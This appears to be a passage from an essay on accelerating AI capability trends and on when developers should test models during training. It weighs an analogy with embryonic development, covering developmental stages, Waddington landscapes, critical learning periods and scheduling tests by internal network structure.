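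OpenAI's loss record shows an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Most of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the first line averages one quick improvement with several years in which loss barely moved. Those slow years account for part of the contrast.

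The acceleration may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. Pachocki's account partly supports this, since he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. The faster pace could continue, though, if AI's contribution to research keeps growing.

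Measured success at everyday research work has risen less abruptly than success on the exploit test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success on internal tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The odds of success rose a little under threefold, compared with about 250-fold for Firefox exploits between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of general ability, but average success at work can rise slowly while a narrow and dangerous skill improves sharply.

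The faster trends leave less time between tests. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph. At that rate, it would rise 14.5 points between tests six months apart, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach 0.70 in less than five months. It would then take about seven weeks to pass through the whole range in which Pachocki expects new abilities.

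## Does the comparison with embryonic development hold?

The shorter the time between tests, the more a developer needs to know when a new ability is about to form during training. Embryologists have long studied a similar problem, because an embryo changes continuously yet gains its organs in a predictable order. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares examining only finished models to an autopsy, which reveals the cause of death too late to prevent it. Researchers who watched a model's mechanisms form, as embryologists watch organs form, might notice the precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene during training.

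Wang (2020), in *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology*, sensibly proposes that comparisons between networks and brains help science only if they yield testable predictions. A comparison with embryos should also help someone decide when to test a model's capabilities.

### Stages, branch points and critical periods

Embryos of one species pass through recognisable stages in a fixed order. Viktor Hamburger and Howard Hamilton published the standard stages for the chick in 1951, dividing its three weeks in the egg into 46 stages. They defined the stages by visible form rather than age, because embryos incubated for the same time can differ a good deal, depending on temperature and other conditions. Stages 7 to 14, for example, are based on the number of somites, paired blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscles. An embryo has four pairs at stage 8 and ten at stage 10.

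As an embryo grows, its cells commit to different fates. In 1957 the biologist Conrad Waddington drew this as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, where each fork is a choice between two fates. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* (Sáez, Briscoe and Rand, 2022) describes the modern mathematical version. Each stable cell type is the low point of a basin, and a saddle is the lowest pass between two basins. Signals from other cells reshape the landscape. In one arrangement, a signal shrinks an uncommitted cell's basin until its low point meets a saddle and both disappear, so the cell has to move to the fate beyond that saddle. Sáez and colleagues propose that this is how mouse stem cells become either neural tissue or caudal epiblast, a tissue at the tail end of the embryo.

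The standard equation for a low point meeting a saddle is

dx/dt = r + x²

where x is the cell's state and r is the strength of the signal, measured from its critical level. If r is −0.01, the cell can rest at x = −0.1 indefinitely. If r is +0.01, it has no resting place, and it passes through the gap in about π/√r, or 31, units of time. A small, smooth change in the signal therefore decides whether the cell changes type at all, which is why the landscape appeals to people who study sudden abilities.

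Development also has critical periods, when a disturbance does lasting harm that it would not do later. The longer researchers keep one of a kitten's eyes closed from birth, the worse the kitten's sight in that eye. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reports that in people, uncorrected eye defects during the same phase of development cause amblyopia (poor vision in one eye) in one adult in fifty. These examples come from after birth, when the brain is already learning from what the eyes see, so they are closer to the training of a network than the growth of an embryo is.

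### A body plan for a language model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, took the comparison furthest. They used the small language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. Each token of text, together with the words before it, plays the part of a cell, and the model's 16 attention heads play the part of genes. Biologists can describe a cell by how active each of its genes is. Wang and colleagues describe a token by a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head:

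χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

To estimate χ, they make many small random changes to one head's parameters. ΔL is the resulting rise in the model's average loss L, and ℓ is the loss on the token in question. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. A negative χ suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive χ suggests that it hinders the prediction.

The team calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens. It then used UMAP, a method biologists use to map gene activity, to place tokens with similar lists close together. At the end of training, the map looks like a long, thin animal, which the team calls the rainbow serpent. A token's position along the body depends on whether the heads as a whole support or suppress it, and this one direction accounts for 95% of the variation.

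Early in training, different kinds of token are mixed along the body. As induction heads form, tokens that continue a repeated pattern move to one side and the body thickens. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of those tokens' variation that lies across the body rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. The map also showed a structure nobody had been looking for, a "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, with longer runs of spaces further out. The model seems to have learned to count spaces, though Wang and colleagues can't yet explain how.

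When the analysis was repeated on three more models with different seeds, the same kinds of token ended up in similar parts of the body, even though different heads were responsible. How the fin formed varied more. A cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the body during training in only two of the four runs. Overall organisation may therefore be more reproducible than the timing of individual abilities, which differed widely between seeds in the Pythia models.

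The timing of the induction pattern is the most useful detail for a tester. The susceptibilities for repeated patterns began to rise slowly around step 2,000, but most of the improvement in in-context learning came after step 8,500. Training compute grew more than fourfold between those steps, so a developer who inspected the model each time compute grew fourfold would have had at least one chance to see the early rise. But these researchers knew which pattern to follow because others had already explained induction heads.

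The map also differs from a growing body because its points are a fixed sample of text, which do not divide or commit to a fate. They move because the model comes to process them differently. UMAP can also distort distances, although the team discarded any feature that disappeared when they changed UMAP's settings.

### Memories that branch

A simpler network matches Waddington's forks more closely. In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) trained a network that recognises handwritten digits by comparing them with 100 internal memories, each an image. One setting, n, controls how strongly the closest matches dominate.

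With n at 30, all the memories first came to look like a 1. Groups of them then split off in turn. The network learned 4s after about 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and 9s, 7s, 5s and 6s at about 1,300. The memories that became 3s and 5s were identical until epoch 1,800. The order was much the same from one run to the next. With n at 3, the memories all drifted apart at the same time instead of splitting off in groups, and the network began to recognise some examples of almost every digit at about the same point in training.

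The comparison meets Wang's standard because Waddington's picture predicts forks with two branches and reproducible intermediate states, and Boukacem and colleagues found both. But the prediction holds only for some settings of one small network, so the result gives no reason to assume that a large language model learns through such forks.

### Do networks have critical periods?

Achille and colleagues looked for critical periods in networks that classify small photographs. They first trained each network on blurred images, which they made by shrinking the photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained it on sharp images for another 160 epochs. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was up to three times as high as without any blur. In another experiment, they blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when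 the blur began. It did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning and little or none late in training.

The effect also depended on the kind of disturbance. Turning the images upside down caused no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because a network trained on blurred images learns to ignore fine detail, while it learns nothing from noise. Achille and colleagues concluded that critical periods can arise from learning itself, without the biochemical changes that biologists believe cause them in animals. They did not claim that networks are a valid model of the brain.

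Later work suggests that the damage is largely reversible. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) reproduced the effect, then nearly closed the gap by resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the sharp images arrived. In the main experiments of both studies, the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, to about a sixth of its original value by epoch 60 and little more than 1% by epoch 140. Much of the network's apparent maturation therefore came from the learning rate schedule. Achille and colleagues had also seen a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was very low, and Pawlak suggests that a low rate can itself prevent recovery.

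Language models show even less sign of a critical period. People find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language completely. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on two languages, either together or one after the other. The models learned the second language as well or better when it came later, and they forgot the first once training on it stopped. Both human patterns appeared only when the researchers added a penalty that made the parameters harder to change. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) found no clear critical period in models trained on speech.

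The order of the training data can still have lasting effects. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that speech models kept traces of a language they learned early, even though their capacity to change stayed fixed throughout. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data improved later question-answering most when it came before ordinary language training. It helped less in the middle and, on average, not at all afterwards.

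The best time for an intervention can also depend on how people will generate text with the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that added material such as refusals and explanations of harm to the training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The additions began at the start of training, or after 20% or 60% of its 600 billion tokens. Later starts often gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning worked best with a method that steers the model away from text it predicts will be harmful. Developers can't conclude from these studies that one particular stretch of training needs the closest monitoring.

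### Where the comparison breaks down

An embryo develops as one organism, but a series of models of increasing size consists of separate networks. GPT-3's versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters were each trained from scratch, so they are more like a cat and a lion than a kitten and a cat. Discussions of emergence often fail to distinguish differences between models of different sizes from changes in one model during training. Kendiukhov's review, for example, begins with abilities that smaller models lack and then explains them as transitions during training.

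That step has some support. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss perform alike whatever their size, so loss could serve as a rough measure of developmental stage for models trained on the same data. But small models can differ from large ones in ways that more training doesn't remove. One-layer transformers, for example, normally never form induction heads, however long they train. Matching models by compute has problems too. A run that will use 16 units of compute has used 4 units when it is a quarter finished, the same as a completed model trained with 4 units. But the completed model is usually smaller, and its learning rate has already come down, so a developer can learn little for certain about one by testing the other.

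An embryo also builds much of its structure before it has any experience to learn from. Raghavan and Thomson (2019), in *Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise*, describe how waves of spontaneous activity in the retina help wire the eye to the brain days before an animal opens its eyes. This process is part of an inherited programme that natural selection has refined. An ordinary network, by contrast, has its full architecture before training begins, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss that depends on the data. With different data, it may develop different abilities, as in Krajewski and colleagues' experiments.

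Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, look for selection in the research field instead. Published algorithms vary, researchers copy features from earlier ones, and successful features spread. They use "development" for everything that turns the written description of an algorithm into a trained model, much as an embryo turns genes into a body. Some inventions make new designs less likely to fail during this process. Researchers once had to work out by hand how the loss changes with each parameter, and a mistake could ruin a new design. Software now does this automatically, so researchers can try more designs.

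Their account is qualitative, as they acknowledge, but it does provide something like inheritance. Researchers keep designs that train reliably and score well. But nothing in that process favours designs whose abilities appear in a fixed order, which is what a tester needs.

Biologists can also calibrate their stages on many embryos, whereas a developer usually trains a frontier model once. Wang and colleagues compared four runs, but even then a structure that appears in all four could be missing from about half of all such runs. One that appears in two could occur in anywhere from 7% to 93% of runs.

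The landscape is a less settled model in biology than its popularity suggests. Sáez and colleagues stress that the height of the ground alone does not determine a cell's path. *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation* (2025) argues that random variation in gene activity makes the landscape unsuitable as a general framework. Biologists also disagree about particular forks. In the early mouse embryo, cells of the inner cell mass become either epiblast, which forms the body, or primitive endoderm, a supporting tissue. Some researchers have explained this choice by the disappearance of a basin. In *A geometrical model of cell fate specification in the mouse blastocyst* (2024), Raju and Siggia think it more likely that a signal switches the exit route from one fate to the other.

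Networks fit the picture better in one respect, since training moves roughly downhill on a loss. But the loss landscape keeps its shape as long as the data and the training objective stay the same. In the earlier model of two parts that are useless without each other, the ability rises late because training starts near a saddle and leaves it slowly, not because the landscape changes. The nearest equivalent of an embryo's signals is a change that developers make, such as a new mix of data or the start of reinforcement learning. Those changes are good times for an extra test, whatever the compute total.

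Biological stages are partly conventions. A chick embryo adds a pair of somites about every 90 minutes, and Hamburger and Hamilton began a new stage at every third pair, although the pairs in between form in the same way. Hoogland and colleagues also had to choose where to divide training into stages. They smoothed the curve of the local learning coefficient and drew a boundary wherever its slope, measured against the logarithm of training time, came close enough to zero. A different cut-off could have given more or fewer stages. They also expect the changes in larger models to be more gradual. A list of training stages is therefore not evidence that abilities appear suddenly.

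### Testing by form instead of age

Hamburger and Hamilton's decision to stage embryos by form rather than age suggests a better way to time some AI tests. A developer could schedule a test for when a particular structure has formed inside the network, instead of after a set number of training steps or amount of compute. Steps and compute measure a network's age, and networks of the same age can be at different points in their development. In Howe's experiments, for example, copying took longer to appear when the learning rate was lower.

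Howe's ratio rule, which puts copying at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the previous-token head forms, shows the advantage. Suppose that the head forms at step 5,000 in one run and, because of a lower learning rate, at step 12,000 in another:

| | Faster run | Slower run |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head forms | step 5,000 | step 12,000 |
| Copying expected | steps 5,550 to 6,800 | steps 13,320 to 16,320 |
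| Test fixed at step 7,000 | just after copying appears | more than 6,000 steps too early |

In both runs, a test triggered by the head's appearance would come before copying. A developer could then repeat the test at short intervals until the ability appeared or the predicted period had passed.

This works only if the developer knows which structures matter. Every normal chick forms somites, anyone with a microscope can count them, and embryologists have watched enough limb buds to know that they become limbs. Nobody has identified the structures in a network that come before the ability to write exploits. What a tester sees inside a network also depends on what the tester chooses to measure. Wang and colleagues measured 16 attention heads and leave open whether their maps would reveal anything useful in larger models.

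With a general method, researchers noticed the spacing fin on the map without that knowledge, but they had to examine its tokens to work out what the model might be doing with them. Like the local learning coefficient, such maps could prompt a developer to run more tests without indicating which ones, and they might miss a narrow dangerous skill. The developer would therefore still need scheduled tests.
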